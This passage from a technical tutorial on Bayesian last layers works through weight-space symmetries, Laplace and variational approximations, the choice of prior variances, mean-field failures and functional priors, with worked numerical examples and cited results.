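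Kurle and colleagues call this extra penalty the invariance gap. At the optimum, the KL penalty can't exceed the greatest possible improvement in fit over the prior, which is 10 nats if all ten outcomes equal 1. With 15 or more copies, the gap alone exceeds that limit, so the optimum is a distribution with worse predictions. A KL penalty on functions would not penalise weight directions that leave f unchanged, and the same mean-field family would then give the exact posterior over f.

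In weight space, one can avoid the problem by using a full covariance matrix, which represents the correlations between the weights on duplicate features, or by removing the duplicates. But removing them changes the prior on f. Two identical features with prior variance σ_w² on each weight contribute as much prior variance to f as one feature with weight variance 2σ_w², so the remaining feature's prior weight variance must double to keep the predictions the same.

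### Rescaled features give a different prior

A last layer's kernel, σ_w² φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), depends on how the network is parameterised because it is computed from the features. Inference over function values uses this kernel, so it also depends on the parameterisation, although it is often recommended on the grounds that functions do not.

Take the earlier example with features (1, x), σ_w² = σ² = 1, and outcomes 1 and 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, where the variance of f(2) was 2.0. Doubling the features to (2, 2x) and halving a trained network's output weights leaves its predictions unchanged. But suppose the builder keeps the prior N(0, I) and recomputes the posterior.

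In weight space, the matrix A = I + 4ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the original feature matrix, has rows (9, 4) and (4, 5) and determinant 29. The new feature vector at x = 2 is (2, 4), and A⁻¹ times this vector is (−6, 28)/29. The variance is therefore (2 × (−6) + 4 × 28)/29 = 100/29 ≈ 3.45.

In function space, the kernel is four times as large. C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 9), and f(2) has prior variance 20 and covariances k_x = (4, 12) with the two outcomes. Conditioning on the data reduces the variance of f(2) by 480/29, to 20 − 480/29 = 100/29.

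The two computations still agree, as they must, but their answer has changed. Doubling the features has the same effect as quadrupling σ_w², so the prior shrinks the function towards zero less strongly, and the posterior mean at x = 2 also moves, from 2.0 to 2.62.

More generally, replacing φ with Rφ while keeping the prior changes the kernel to σ_w² φ(x)ᵀRᵀRφ(x′). The kernel stays the same for every choice of features only if RᵀR = I, which holds for permutations, sign flips and rotations but not for rescaling. For any other invertible R, the weights need the prior covariance σ_w²(RRᵀ)⁻¹ to preserve the predictions.

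Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights in ordinary training, should in principle determine the scale. In the two-weight network, the penalty w₁² + w₂² for a given product w₁w₂ is smallest when the weights have equal size. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that a whole ReLU network also has a single rescaling that minimizes the penalty. But when they trained small networks of 392 weights with weight decay, none of the networks reached it. So the scale of the features, and with it the last layer's prior over functions, depends partly on the details of training.

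Tuning σ_w² corrects for features that are all too large by the same factor, but no single value can correct for units with different scales. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on the training data before choosing the prior makes the result independent of how training scaled the individual units. This is also a modelling choice, because it gives features that hardly vary in the training data as much prior influence as the rest.

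### Symmetries in whole networks

When every layer is Bayesian, all these redundancies are present at once, and most research on their effects concerns this case.

Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, studied permutations. They first fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit settled halfway between them rather than on one of them. For a network, the halfway point can be a bad choice of weights. In the network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), the weights (α, −α) and (−α, α) both give the function α|x|, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives the zero function.

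Gelberg and colleagues' remedy is to train as if the approximate posterior were an average over all permuted copies of itself. In the two-weight network, with α = 0.2, this reduced the mean squared test error from 0.18 to 0.12, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.19 and 0.16. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the gain was clearer but tiny. Accuracy rose from 88.38% to at most 88.42% with five hidden units, and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30. They also prove that in wide networks with one hidden layer, some equivalent copies lie close together relative to the size of the weights, so the problem may grow with width. Networks of 30 units are too small to show whether it becomes serious.

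Roy and colleagues report much larger effects for continuous redundancies. They compared two ways of predicting from a Laplace approximation over all weights. One draws weights from the Gaussian and runs the network with them. The other uses the same draws in a linearised network, which approximates the original network's output as a linear function of the weights around their trained values. They also tested a Laplace approximation over the last layer alone. The table gives the average test accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

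| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, no posterior | 98.8% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Laplace over all weights, original network | 15.7% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Laplace over all weights, linearised network | 93.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Laplace over the last layer | 98.7% | 90.1% | 89.9% |

The two-weight network w₁ReLU(w₂x) shows why the linearised network predicts so much better than the original, despite being a cruder model. For positive weights, the network's slope for positive x is w₁w₂, so the settings equivalent to (1, 1) lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At (1, 1), this curve runs in the direction (1, −1). To first order, the data don't constrain movement in that direction, so the Laplace approximation leaves the wide prior variance there. But the points (1 + t, 1 − t) lie on a straight line that leaves the curve, and the network's slope at these points is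 1 − t², which falls to zero at t = 1. In the linearised network the slope remains 1 for every t, so the same random draws leave the function unchanged.

A last layer is linear in its weights, so moving them in a straight line along a redundant direction leaves the function unchanged. This fits the accuracies in the table, although the comparison isn't quite even. Roy and colleagues tuned the prior separately for the last layer, whereas the two methods over all weights shared a prior tuned for the original network. On CIFAR-10 they also had to use only the last 1,000 weights, because the full layer was too large. In support of their explanation, they found that computing the curvature from more data points, which leaves fewer redundant directions, improved the fit of the sampled networks.

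They also propose a method that samples weights by a random walk. At each step, it recomputes which directions change the predictions on the training data and moves only in those directions. It reached 98.7% on MNIST without linearisation. In his 2026 slides, Hauberg says this kind of random walk takes too much computation to be worthwhile, and writes of the group's methods, "we currently do not recommend our own stuff". He still considers redundancy a central difficulty, though he thinks it matters little in small models and more as networks grow.

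Redundancy also makes it harder to judge an approximate posterior by its weights. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 networks independently for each of three image tasks and measured how far the weights drawn by various approximations were from those of the trained networks, before and after removing permutations and rescalings. On the 100-class task CIFAR-100, the distance was 5.7 for a Laplace approximation around one network and 0.6 for a combination of ten such approximations. Removing the symmetries changed these distances to 7.0 and 4.3, so the combination's relative advantage was much smaller. On MNIST, its relative advantage grew, as the distances went from 10.6 and 1.8 to 9.5 and 0.8. The trained networks used as the reference also need not be distributed like draws from the exact posterior. Comparing predictions avoids the problem of symmetries, and Laurent and colleagues found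 that independently trained CIFAR-100 networks always disagreed to a similar extent, with no sign that any two had learned the same function.

Permutations also matter when combining posteriors from separately trained networks. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained pairs of mean-field posteriors on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then averaged their means and standard deviations without matching the hidden units. At 32 times the usual width, the network using only the averaged means worked fairly well, but predictions averaged over random draws of the weights were far less accurate. Because the units didn't correspond, averaging the means weakened each hidden layer's signal while the random variation in the weights stayed the same, so the variance of this noise relative to the signal was about four times as large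 as in the original posteriors. Halving the averaged standard deviations recovered most of the lost accuracy at this width.

Two separately trained last layers can be compared by their function values at shared inputs but not by their output weights, because the tenth feature of one network doesn't correspond to the tenth feature of the other. The same is true of a single network before and after further training changes its features.

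### Averaging over all the copies

The standard reply to the identifiability argument is that having different weights for the same function does not harm exact Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weight settings. If the posterior consists of S equivalent copies of one region, each with probability 1/S, averaging over all of them gives the same prediction as averaging over one. Gelberg and colleagues can therefore train with an average over permuted copies and predict with a single copy, and any benefit comes from the training objective.

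For a last layer with Gaussian noise, the formulas in the previous section give the exact average even with duplicate features. Suppose the two-point example has two copies of the feature x, each with prior variance 0.5 on its weight. The kernel is still 1 + xx′, so the variance of f(2) is still 2.0. The posterior over the two slope weights is wide in the direction that leaves their sum unchanged, but this width doesn't affect f, which depends only on the sum. Redundant features change exact predictions only if they change the prior over functions, as they would here if each copy had prior variance 1.

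Exact averaging over the weights of a whole network is intractable, but sampling can approximate it more closely than a mean-field Gaussian can. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found that chains that had not converged over the weights could still give highly accurate predictions in classification. One possible explanation is symmetry. Symmetric copies of a region of weight space give the same functions, so a chain can stay in one copy without missing any functions from the others. It could still miss functions found only outside those copies, and accurate predictions don't prove that the uncertainty is right.

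Kobialka and colleagues tested this with far more sampling, up to 10 million draws from 10,000 separate chains. For a fully connected network on a regression task and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the log probability assigned to test outcomes levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. The larger networks learned from the data even though many of their individual weights had posteriors almost identical to their priors. The weights were correlated in intricate ways, and the predictions were good.

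Their simplest model shows how the data can strongly affect the posterior while leaving each weight's own distribution almost unchanged. The function is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the sum of M products, each of one first-layer weight and one second-layer weight. If the data fix the slope at 1, symmetry makes every weight's posterior mean 0, and for large M its variance is almost the prior variance. The information is in the covariance between the two weights in each product, which is 1/M. With M = 100, each covariance is only 0.01, but together they add up to the slope of 1. A mean-field posterior with the same means and variances sets all these covariances to zero, so its average slope is 0. To fit the data, a mean-field posterior must have nonzero weight means, which restricts it to one of the many equivalent solutions.

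## Fitting a distribution over the output weights

The exact formulas for the posterior over w assume Gaussian noise, known variances and features that no longer change. In practice, users often need to predict classes and almost always have to choose σ_w² and σ². The decision about when to train the features comes earlier and affects both.

### Training the features first or jointly

The simpler procedure is to train the network in the ordinary way, freeze the hidden layers and then fit a distribution over w. It works on any existing network. Joint training fits the hidden layers and the distribution in a single run, so the features can adapt to the uncertainty estimate as well as to the prediction. However, it requires retraining and can overfit badly.

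*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov, 2025) lists options between the two, such as starting joint training from a trained network. The paper is about deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Bayesian last layer is the special case with a linear kernel on those features, so it can have the same problems.

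For regression, frozen features are the better starting point. The posterior over w is then exact, so bad error bars must come from the features, the prior or the noise model.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, apply the Laplace approximation to the output weights of a trained classifier. With two classes, the network has a single score, f(x) = wᵀφ(x), and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into the probability of the first class. The procedure has five steps:

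1. Train the network as usual and keep its output weights, ŵ. Weight decay plays the role of the Gaussian prior, so ŵ is approximately the peak of the posterior.
2. Run the training data through the network once and add up A = I/σ_w² + Σ p(1 − p)φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, where p is the network's probability for each training input.
3. Invert A to get the covariance Σ_w.
4. For a new input, compute the mean score ŵᵀφ(x) and its variance v = φ(x)ᵀΣ_wφ(x).
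5. Divide the mean score by √(1 + πv/8) and apply the logistic function.

The matrix A is the same as in regression, except that p(1 − p) replaces 1/σ². A training point with p = 0.5 has weight 0.25, and one with p = 0.99 has weight 0.0099. If a network fits its training labels with near certainty, the data add little precision and the posterior stays close to the prior. The error bars then depend mostly on σ_w².

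Step 5 approximates the average of the logistic function over the Gaussian distribution of the score. With a mean score of 4 and a variance of 10, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.86. A mean score of zero still gives a probability of 0.5, so the predicted class never changes. A builder can therefore add the method to a finished binary classifier without losing accuracy.

Kristiadi and colleagues wanted to correct a specific fault. Hein and others had proved in 2019 that if one multiplies almost any input to a ReLU classifier by a large enough number δ, the classifier's confidence comes as close to 1 as one likes. The score grows in proportion to δ, and nothing offsets it. With a Gaussian over the output weights, the standard deviation of the score also grows in proportion to δ, so the ratio in step 5 settles at a finite value. The theorem states that as δ goes to infinity, the confidence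 approaches a limit no higher than

logistic(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where μ is the mean of the Gaussian and λ the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance.

This limit is below 1 but can be extremely close to it. If ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ = 0.1, the bound differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹¹. The inequality behind the bound also holds at every input, near the data or far from it, because the mean score is at most ‖μ‖‖φ(x)‖ and its variance is at least λ‖φ(x)‖². A bound near one half would therefore force low confidence on familiar inputs too. So the theorem rules out complete certainty, but it doesn't prove that confidence is lower far from the data than near it. It covers only two classes and the approximation in step 5, and it concerns inputs far larger in magnitude than an unfamiliar photograph.

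The experiments fit this reading. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues fed the network noise images multiplied by 100. The Laplace approximation lowered average confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6%, but it also lowered confidence on real test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. On the ten MNIST digits, with noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell only from 100% to 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small in the MNIST experiment.

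They had also chosen σ_w² to favor high probability for the correct labels on validation data and high uncertainty on uniform noise. Part of the success on scaled noise therefore comes from tuning on noise. With ŵ held fixed, raising σ_w² cannot raise confidence. If the data contribute curvature h in some direction, the posterior variance there is σ_w²/(1 + σ_w²h), which cannot exceed 1/h when h > 0. If h = 0, the variance equals σ_w² and has no upper limit.

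With many classes, the joint covariance of all output weights is too large to store, so Kristiadi and colleagues approximate it by the Kronecker product of one matrix over classes and one over features. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the two matrices have 5.2 million entries in total, or 21 megabytes. Under this approximation, the covariance between class scores is the same for every input except for a scale factor that depends on φ(x).

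Their algorithm also adds the square root of the prior precision to each factor separately. Multiplying the factors out gives the prior precision 1/σ_w² plus cross terms, which make the posterior too narrow. Suppose there are 50,000 training points and σ_w² = 1. In a feature direction that no training point covers, the variance should be 1. If the class factor has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the algorithm gives a precision of 1 + √50,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3.2, and a variance of only 0.31.

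The method is fast. On CIFAR-10, fitting the last layer took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network and at least 100 for Laplace approximations over all layers.

In regression with Gaussian noise, the Laplace approximation is exact if ŵ is the ridge solution for the chosen variances. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to noise that varies with the input. The network has a second output, h²(x), which estimates the noise variance, and each training point adds φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ/h²(x) to the precision. Noisy observations therefore count for less, and the posterior variance of f(x) can be small even at an input where outcomes vary widely.

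### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison and colleagues learn a Gaussian q over the output weights, with mean m and covariance S, by gradient ascent on the variational lower bound. What makes this cheap is that in regression the average over q has a closed form:

E_q[(y − wᵀφ)²] = (y − mᵀφ)² + φᵀSφ

The objective, divided by the number of data points, is therefore

(1/N) Σ [log p(y | m) − φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)/(2σ²)] − (1/N) KL(q‖p)

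where log p(y | m) is the log probability of an outcome if the output weights were exactly m. This is ordinary training with two additional penalties, one on the variance of f(x) at the training inputs and one on the distance from the prior. No step draws random weights. The first part is a sum over data points, so a mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, which isn't true of the exact marginal likelihood.

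The earlier two-point example provides a check. With m and S set to the exact posterior, the fit term (before dividing by N) is −2.54 and the KL divergence is 0.80. The bound is −3.34, which is exactly log p(y). If S must be diagonal, the best bound is −3.43.

For regression with frozen features, the variational fit converges to a posterior that one matrix inversion would give directly. The method is more useful for classification and for joint training, where the gradient also reaches the hidden layers.

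In classification each class j has its own mean m_j and covariance S_j, and Harrison and colleagues drop the covariances between classes. The difficult term is the average of the log of the summed exponentials of the scores, which has no closed form. They replace it with an upper bound on it,

log Σ_j exp(m_jᵀφ + ½φᵀS_jφ),

plus half a noise variance in each exponent if the model has noisy scores. The bound moves the average inside the logarithm, where a Gaussian has an exact formula. It can be loose. For two classes whose scores both have mean 0 and variance 4, the true average is about 1.3 and the bound is 2.7.

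This looseness affects the error bars in a predictable direction. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to S_j to zero gives

S_j⁻¹ = I/σ_w² + Σ p̃_j φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ

where p̃_j is the softmax probability of class j computed from the exponents above. Without the extra bound, the weight on each data point would be the average of p_j(1 − p_j) under q, which is never more than 0.25. When the network correctly classifies a training image with near certainty, p̃_j is almost 1 for its class, whereas p_j(1 − p_j) is almost 0. The sampling-free objective therefore makes the posterior over that class's weights narrower than ordinary variational inference would. A builder who finds a variational classifier overconfident on unfamiliar inputs should consider this before blaming the features.

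*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) raises a different objection, that the scores are always Gaussian and so can't be skewed or have heavy tails. The same is true of last-layer Laplace.

Harrison and colleagues write S as LLᵀ, with L lower triangular. The variance φᵀSφ is then the sum of the squared entries of Lᵀφ, and the determinant of S can be computed from the diagonal of L, so training never inverts a matrix. Each data point takes time of order D² in regression and D² per class in classification. On CIFAR-10 with a large convolutional network, a training step took 0.338 seconds instead of 0.321, an increase of 5.2%, with unoptimised code.

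With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, however, the factors L contain 2.1 billion numbers. The experiments in the 2026 paper on the software library *probly* use the usual compromise, with full covariances within each class for tabular data and CIFAR-10 but diagonal ones for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. To predict, the library draws 100 sets of scores from the Gaussian and averages their softmax probabilities.

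Harrison and colleagues use the prior N(0, I), which they found reasonable but wide. They note that practitioners commonly normalise regression outcomes, but in their own regression experiments they centred the outcomes without rescaling them, so the prior was tighter relative to the outcomes in some data sets than in others. They found it necessary to clip large gradients late in training, because once σ² is small, a tiny change in the features changes the loss a lot. Momentum gradient descent and AdamW both worked but gave different uncertainty far from the data, so the objective alone doesn't determine the error bars there.

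### Setting the variances, and how features overfit them

σ_w² and σ² remain to be chosen. The usual method maximises the log marginal likelihood,

log p(y) = −½(yᵀC⁻¹y + log det C + N log 2π).

The first term penalises outcomes that the prior makes improbable, and the second penalises priors that spread their probability over many possible data sets. With frozen features, only two variances need to be fitted. After one eigendecomposition of ΦᵀΦ, evaluating each new pair takes time of order D.

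Kim and colleagues instead hold the trained network fixed and choose the prior by the log probability of validation outcomes. Their validation subset comes from the network's training data, so its residuals are smaller than they would be on new data. It is safer to choose the prior using outcomes that were not used to train the features.

Joint training also fits all the hidden weights by maximising log p(y). Averaging over w doesn't protect against overfitting here, because the hidden weights have no distribution to average over. Suppose ten outcomes are random, each +1 or −1, and the hidden layers are flexible enough to memorise them, so that the network's single feature equals the outcome at every training input. With σ_w² = 1, the log marginal likelihood is −10.8 at σ² = 1, 9.9 at σ² = 0.01 and 30.6 at σ² = 0.0001, and it rises without limit as σ² goes to zero. The variance of f(x) at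 the training inputs also goes to zero, even though the network has only memorised random outcomes.

The complexity term does not prevent this overfitting, since log det C falls along with σ². *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) describes how deep kernel learning models can overfit while their apparent complexity is low. According to *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021), this overfitting can be worse than that of an ordinary network. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) explains that maximizing the marginal likelihood encourages correlation between all the data points, even unrelated ones. In the example, the single feature makes every pair of function values perfectly correlated or anticorrelated.

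Fiedler and Lucia nevertheless recommend joint training because, they argue, the determinant term pushes the training features into a low-dimensional subspace, so that an unfamiliar input can be distinguished by features outside it. This works only if unfamiliar inputs do have features outside the subspace, which is impossible in the memorising network because it has only one feature.

To train efficiently, Fiedler and Lucia treat the posterior mean of w as a free variable instead of computing it from the features, so the gradient no longer has to pass through a matrix inverse. The optimum is the same because the terms that contain the mean are smallest at the posterior mean. Fiedler and Lucia still had to stop training early to avoid overfitting.

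Their more useful finding is that choosing the ratio α = σ_w²/σ² by maximising the marginal likelihood gave overconfident extrapolation. The training features span a subspace, and the training data contain almost no information about how large the variance should be outside it. The marginal likelihood was nearly flat as α increased. They therefore reset α to maximise the log probability of validation outcomes. The table gives the average log probability density of test outcomes in their simulation, which had one input and two outputs.

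| Features | α from marginal likelihood | α from validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly | −18.14 | −1.83 |
| Trained first, then frozen | −19.20 | −1.95 |

Resetting α improved the result by more than 16 nats per test point, while joint training improved it by about 0.1 once α was right. One small simulation can't settle how to train features, but it suggests tuning α first. The validation data needs to include inputs outside the training range, since α barely affects predictions inside it.

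Variational training doesn't remove the problem in principle. In regression, the best q makes the lower bound equal to log p(y), so the same features maximize both the bound and the marginal likelihood. Harrison and colleagues expected their posteriors to become too narrow, but found that the randomness of mini-batches prevented this. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* also reports that mini-batches help.

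Their default prior on the noise variance also gives some protection. In the memorising network, it makes σ² stop at about 1/12 instead of falling to zero. With N random outcomes, σ² stops at about 1/(N + 2), so the protection weakens as the data set grows.

Harrison and colleagues compared their variational method with results that Joe Watson and others published in 2021 for a last layer trained on the exact marginal likelihood. Across six small regression data sets, the variational method gave held-out outcomes a higher probability on three, a lower probability on two and the same probability on one. The exact method also learned its prior, while the variational method kept its prior fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

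With enough data, a builder can avoid the memorising problem by training the features on one part of the data and computing the posterior over w, and both variances, on another. A memorised feature does not help predict new outcomes, so w would end up near zero and σ² near the variance of the outcomes.

### When ignoring correlations removes the uncertainty

Diagonal covariances save memory, but they can remove uncertainty where there are no data. For example, suppose the features are φ(x) = (x, |x|), with σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, and the only observation is at x = 1. The features at x = 1 are (1, 1), so the precision matrix A has rows (11, 10) and (10, 11). Its inverse is 1/21 times the matrix with rows (11, −10) and (−10, 11).

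At x = 1 the exact variance of f is (11 − 10 − 10 + 11)/21 = 2/21 ≈ 0.095. At x = −1 the features are (−1, 1), and the variance is (11 + 10 + 10 + 11)/21 = 2. This equals the prior variance because the feature vectors at 1 and −1 are orthogonal, so the observation gives no information about f(−1).

The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight the variance 1/11, the inverse of its diagonal entry in A. The variance of f is then 2/11 ≈ 0.18 at both inputs. This is about twice the correct value at x = 1 and 11 times too small at x = −1, even though there are no observations at x = −1.

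The two features are equal at x = 1, so the observation determines the sum of their weights but not their difference. The weights therefore have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior. At x = −1, f is the difference of the weights. The mean-field approximation ignores the correlation, so it treats this difference as if the data had determined it too. No choice of variances would fix this, because with independent weights the variance of f(x) is x² times the sum of the two weight variances, which is the same at x and −x.

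The failure depends on how one writes the features. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with prior variance 2 on each weight, give the same kernel as x and |x|. Only ReLU(x) is nonzero at x = 1, so A is diagonal and the mean-field posterior is exact. More generally, rotating the features to the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ makes a diagonal covariance exact in regression. The rotation takes one D × D matrix, so it saves nothing in regression, but it can in classification, where all the classes can share it. The diagonal covariance is then only approximate, because each class weights the data points differently.

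*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves a related limit for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussians over all the weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, and a third lies between them and closer to the origin than either, the output variance at the third is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. So if the variance is low at two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin, it must also be low in the gap between them. The limit comes from the family of distributions alone, so a better optimiser or prior can't remove it.

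The restriction is stricter for a last layer on one fixed hidden layer of ReLU units. If the output weights are independent, the variance of f(x) is the sum of each weight's variance times its squared feature. Each squared ReLU feature is a convex function of x, so the variance is convex too. At any point on the line segment between two inputs, the variance is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.

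We can see how this affects predictions in a gap in the data by adding a constant feature and a second observation, at x = −1, to the example.

| Variance of f(x) | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.096 | 0.51 | 0.096 |
| Mean-field posterior | 0.14 | 0.048 | 0.14 |

The exact posterior is about five times as uncertain in the gap as at the data, while the mean-field posterior is three times as certain there.

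A full covariance allows uncertainty in a gap but doesn't guarantee it. If an input's features lie halfway between those of two other inputs, its function value is the average of theirs, so its standard deviation can't exceed the average of theirs. In the example, the uncertainty at x = 0 comes from the difference between its features, (1, 0, 0), and the midpoint of the other two feature vectors, (1, 0, 1).

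Foong and colleagues prove that a network with two or more hidden layers and independent Gaussian distributions over all its weights can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as one likes. But in their experiments, variational inference on deeper networks could still find solutions with too little uncertainty between clusters of data.

### Checks on a fitted last layer

The effective number of directions in weight space that the data determine is the sum of λ/(λ + σ²/σ_w²) over the eigenvalues λ of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the feature matrix. In the example with one observation, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the sum is 0.95 out of 2. A low sum means that the prior supplies most of the uncertainty. If the sum falls sharply during joint training while the marginal likelihood keeps rising, the features may be memorising the outcomes. Training on shuffled outcomes tests for this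 directly, because the fitted σ² should be close to the variance of the outcomes if the features are not memorising them.

**Full versus diagonal covariance.** The KL divergence from the best diagonal Gaussian to the full posterior is ½(Σᵢ log Aᵢᵢ − log det A), which is 0.88 nats in the example with one observation. It doesn't show which inputs the error affects, so it is also necessary to compare the variance of f(x) under the two distributions at individual inputs, including some unlike the training data. If full covariances for every class take too much memory, comparing a few classes is enough.

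Multiplying the prior scale σ_w² by 10 and recomputing the variances with the features fixed shows how much each variance depends on the prior. In the example, the exact variance rises from 0.095 to 0.0995 at x = 1 and from 2 to 20 at x = −1. A variance that grows in full proportion to σ_w² reflects the builder's assumption, and only outcomes at similar inputs can test it. This check needs the full covariance. With the diagonal covariance, the variance rises from 0.18 to 0.20 at both inputs, which would wrongly suggest that the data had determined f(−1).

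## Fitting a distribution over functions

A Gaussian prior on the output weights w gives a prior on functions with kernel σ_w²φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Training sets the features φ, so it also determines how smooth the functions are and how quickly their values at two inputs become unrelated. The modeler controls only the overall scale σ_w², which can't express the knowledge that electricity demand repeats every 24 hours. With a functional prior, the modeler instead chooses a Gaussian process directly, such as one with a periodic kernel, and looks for the network's distribution over functions that is closest to the Gaussian process posterior.

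This changes the model, so predictions can change even if every computation is exact. It also creates a difficulty, because a network with D features can't produce most of the functions that such a Gaussian process generates.

### The functional objective

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the form of the variational lower bound but replace the weights with functions:

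E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(f)‖p(f))

Here q is the distribution over functions that a network with random weights produces, and p is the functional prior. The KL term compares distributions over whole functions, which have no ordinary densities. Sun and colleagues prove that it nevertheless reduces to finite sets of inputs:

KL(q(f)‖p(f)) = sup_Z KL(q(f_Z)‖p(f_Z))

The vector f_Z contains the function values at a finite set Z of measurement points. The supremum is the smallest upper bound on the KL divergence over all choices of Z. Adding a point to Z never lowers the divergence.

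In the earlier two-point example, with features (1, x), prior N(0, I) and the exact posterior as q, the KL divergence over weights is 0.80. The KL divergence over the function value at a single measurement point is 0.48 at x = 0, 0.74 at x = 1 and 0.56 at x = 2. Any two different points give the full 0.80, and a third adds nothing, because two values determine a straight line. More generally, if the prior and posterior of a last layer share D linearly independent features, D measurement points with linearly independent feature vectors reach the supremum.

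With other priors there may be no such stopping point. Sun and colleagues first treated the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the measurement points that minimise the objective. The resulting networks generalised poorly. Their explanation is that the divergence tends to be largest near the training data, where the data have moved the posterior furthest from the prior, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. The two-point example fits this explanation because the single point with the largest divergence is at about x = 0.7, between the two training inputs.

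They therefore sample a new set of inputs at every training step, combining a batch of training inputs with random points from the region where they want predictions. The divergence on a sampled set is never larger than the full divergence, so they favour giving the penalty more weight than the theory prescribes. The objective is still a lower bound on log p(y) if the set contains every training input, but including them all is rarely practical.

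### Too few measurement points

The regression benchmark that Burt and colleagues proposed shows how sampling affects the inferred posterior. The features are fixed and the prior on w is Gaussian, so the exact posterior is known and one can measure the KL divergence to it directly. Test scores alone would be misleading, since bad inference sometimes compensates for a bad model.

One experiment used 20 bell-shaped features, 40 noisy outcomes in two clusters, and ten measurement points, half of them from the data. It compared the exact penalty with three approximations: a fixed set of measurement points, a fresh set at every step, and a fresh set combined with the sampling-based gradient estimator that Sun and colleagues use. All three overfitted to some extent. Using a fresh set at every step came closest to the exact posterior, and adding the gradient estimator generally made the match worse.

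For a fixed set Z and the prior N(0, I), Burt and colleagues derive an equation for the best posterior mean:

(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Π)μ = Φᵀy/σ²

The matrix Π, which replaces the identity matrix in the exact posterior, projects onto the directions in weight space spanned by the features of the measurement points Z. The prior therefore constrains the weights only in these directions, which are the ones that affect predictions at Z. In the other directions, the mean fits the data by maximum likelihood.

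The two-point example shows that the error bars suffer too.

| Measurement points | Mean of f(2) | Variance of f(0) | Variance of f(1) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 and 1 (exact) | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −3.34 |
| Always 0 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −2.43 |
| 0 or 1, drawn afresh each step | 2.53 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −3.08 |

With the measurement point fixed at 0, the objective does not penalise a narrow distribution at x = 1, and the fitted line passes exactly through the noisy outcome there with no uncertainty. Redrawing the point helps, but the error bars are still too narrow at both training inputs. In both cases the objective exceeds log p(y) = −3.34, so it is no longer a lower bound.

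With M measurement points whose features are independent, Π has M eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Averaged over directions, the prior's pull on the mean is M/D of its correct strength. This fraction is 0.5 in the experiment with 20 features and 0.8 in Burt and colleagues' main comparison on real data, which used 100 features and 80 points. A last layer with a Gaussian weight prior can avoid the problem because the exact KL divergence between its weight distributions has a simple formula.

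### Too many measurement points

If p is a Gaussian process with a kernel such as the squared exponential, adding measurement points eventually makes the penalty infinite. For a last layer with D features, D + 1 points are enough.

The matrix Φ_Z then has D + 1 rows and D columns, so there is a nonzero vector c with cᵀΦ_Z = 0. For every w,

cᵀf_Z = cᵀΦ_Z w = 0.

Under q, this combination of function values is therefore zero with probability 1. A Gaussian process is non-degenerate if it has arbitrarily large sets of inputs whose function values have an invertible covariance matrix K_Z. At D + 1 such inputs, cᵀf_Z has positive variance cᵀK_Zc under p, so it is zero with probability 0. KL(q‖p) is infinite because the event cᵀf_Z = 0 has probability 1 under q and probability 0 under p.

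For straight lines and the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the combination is f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2). Its variance under the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) is 1.42. If q gave the combination a small standard deviation s instead of zero, it alone would add about 2.0 nats to the divergence at s = 0.1 and 4.3 nats at s = 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in s would add another 2.3 nats.

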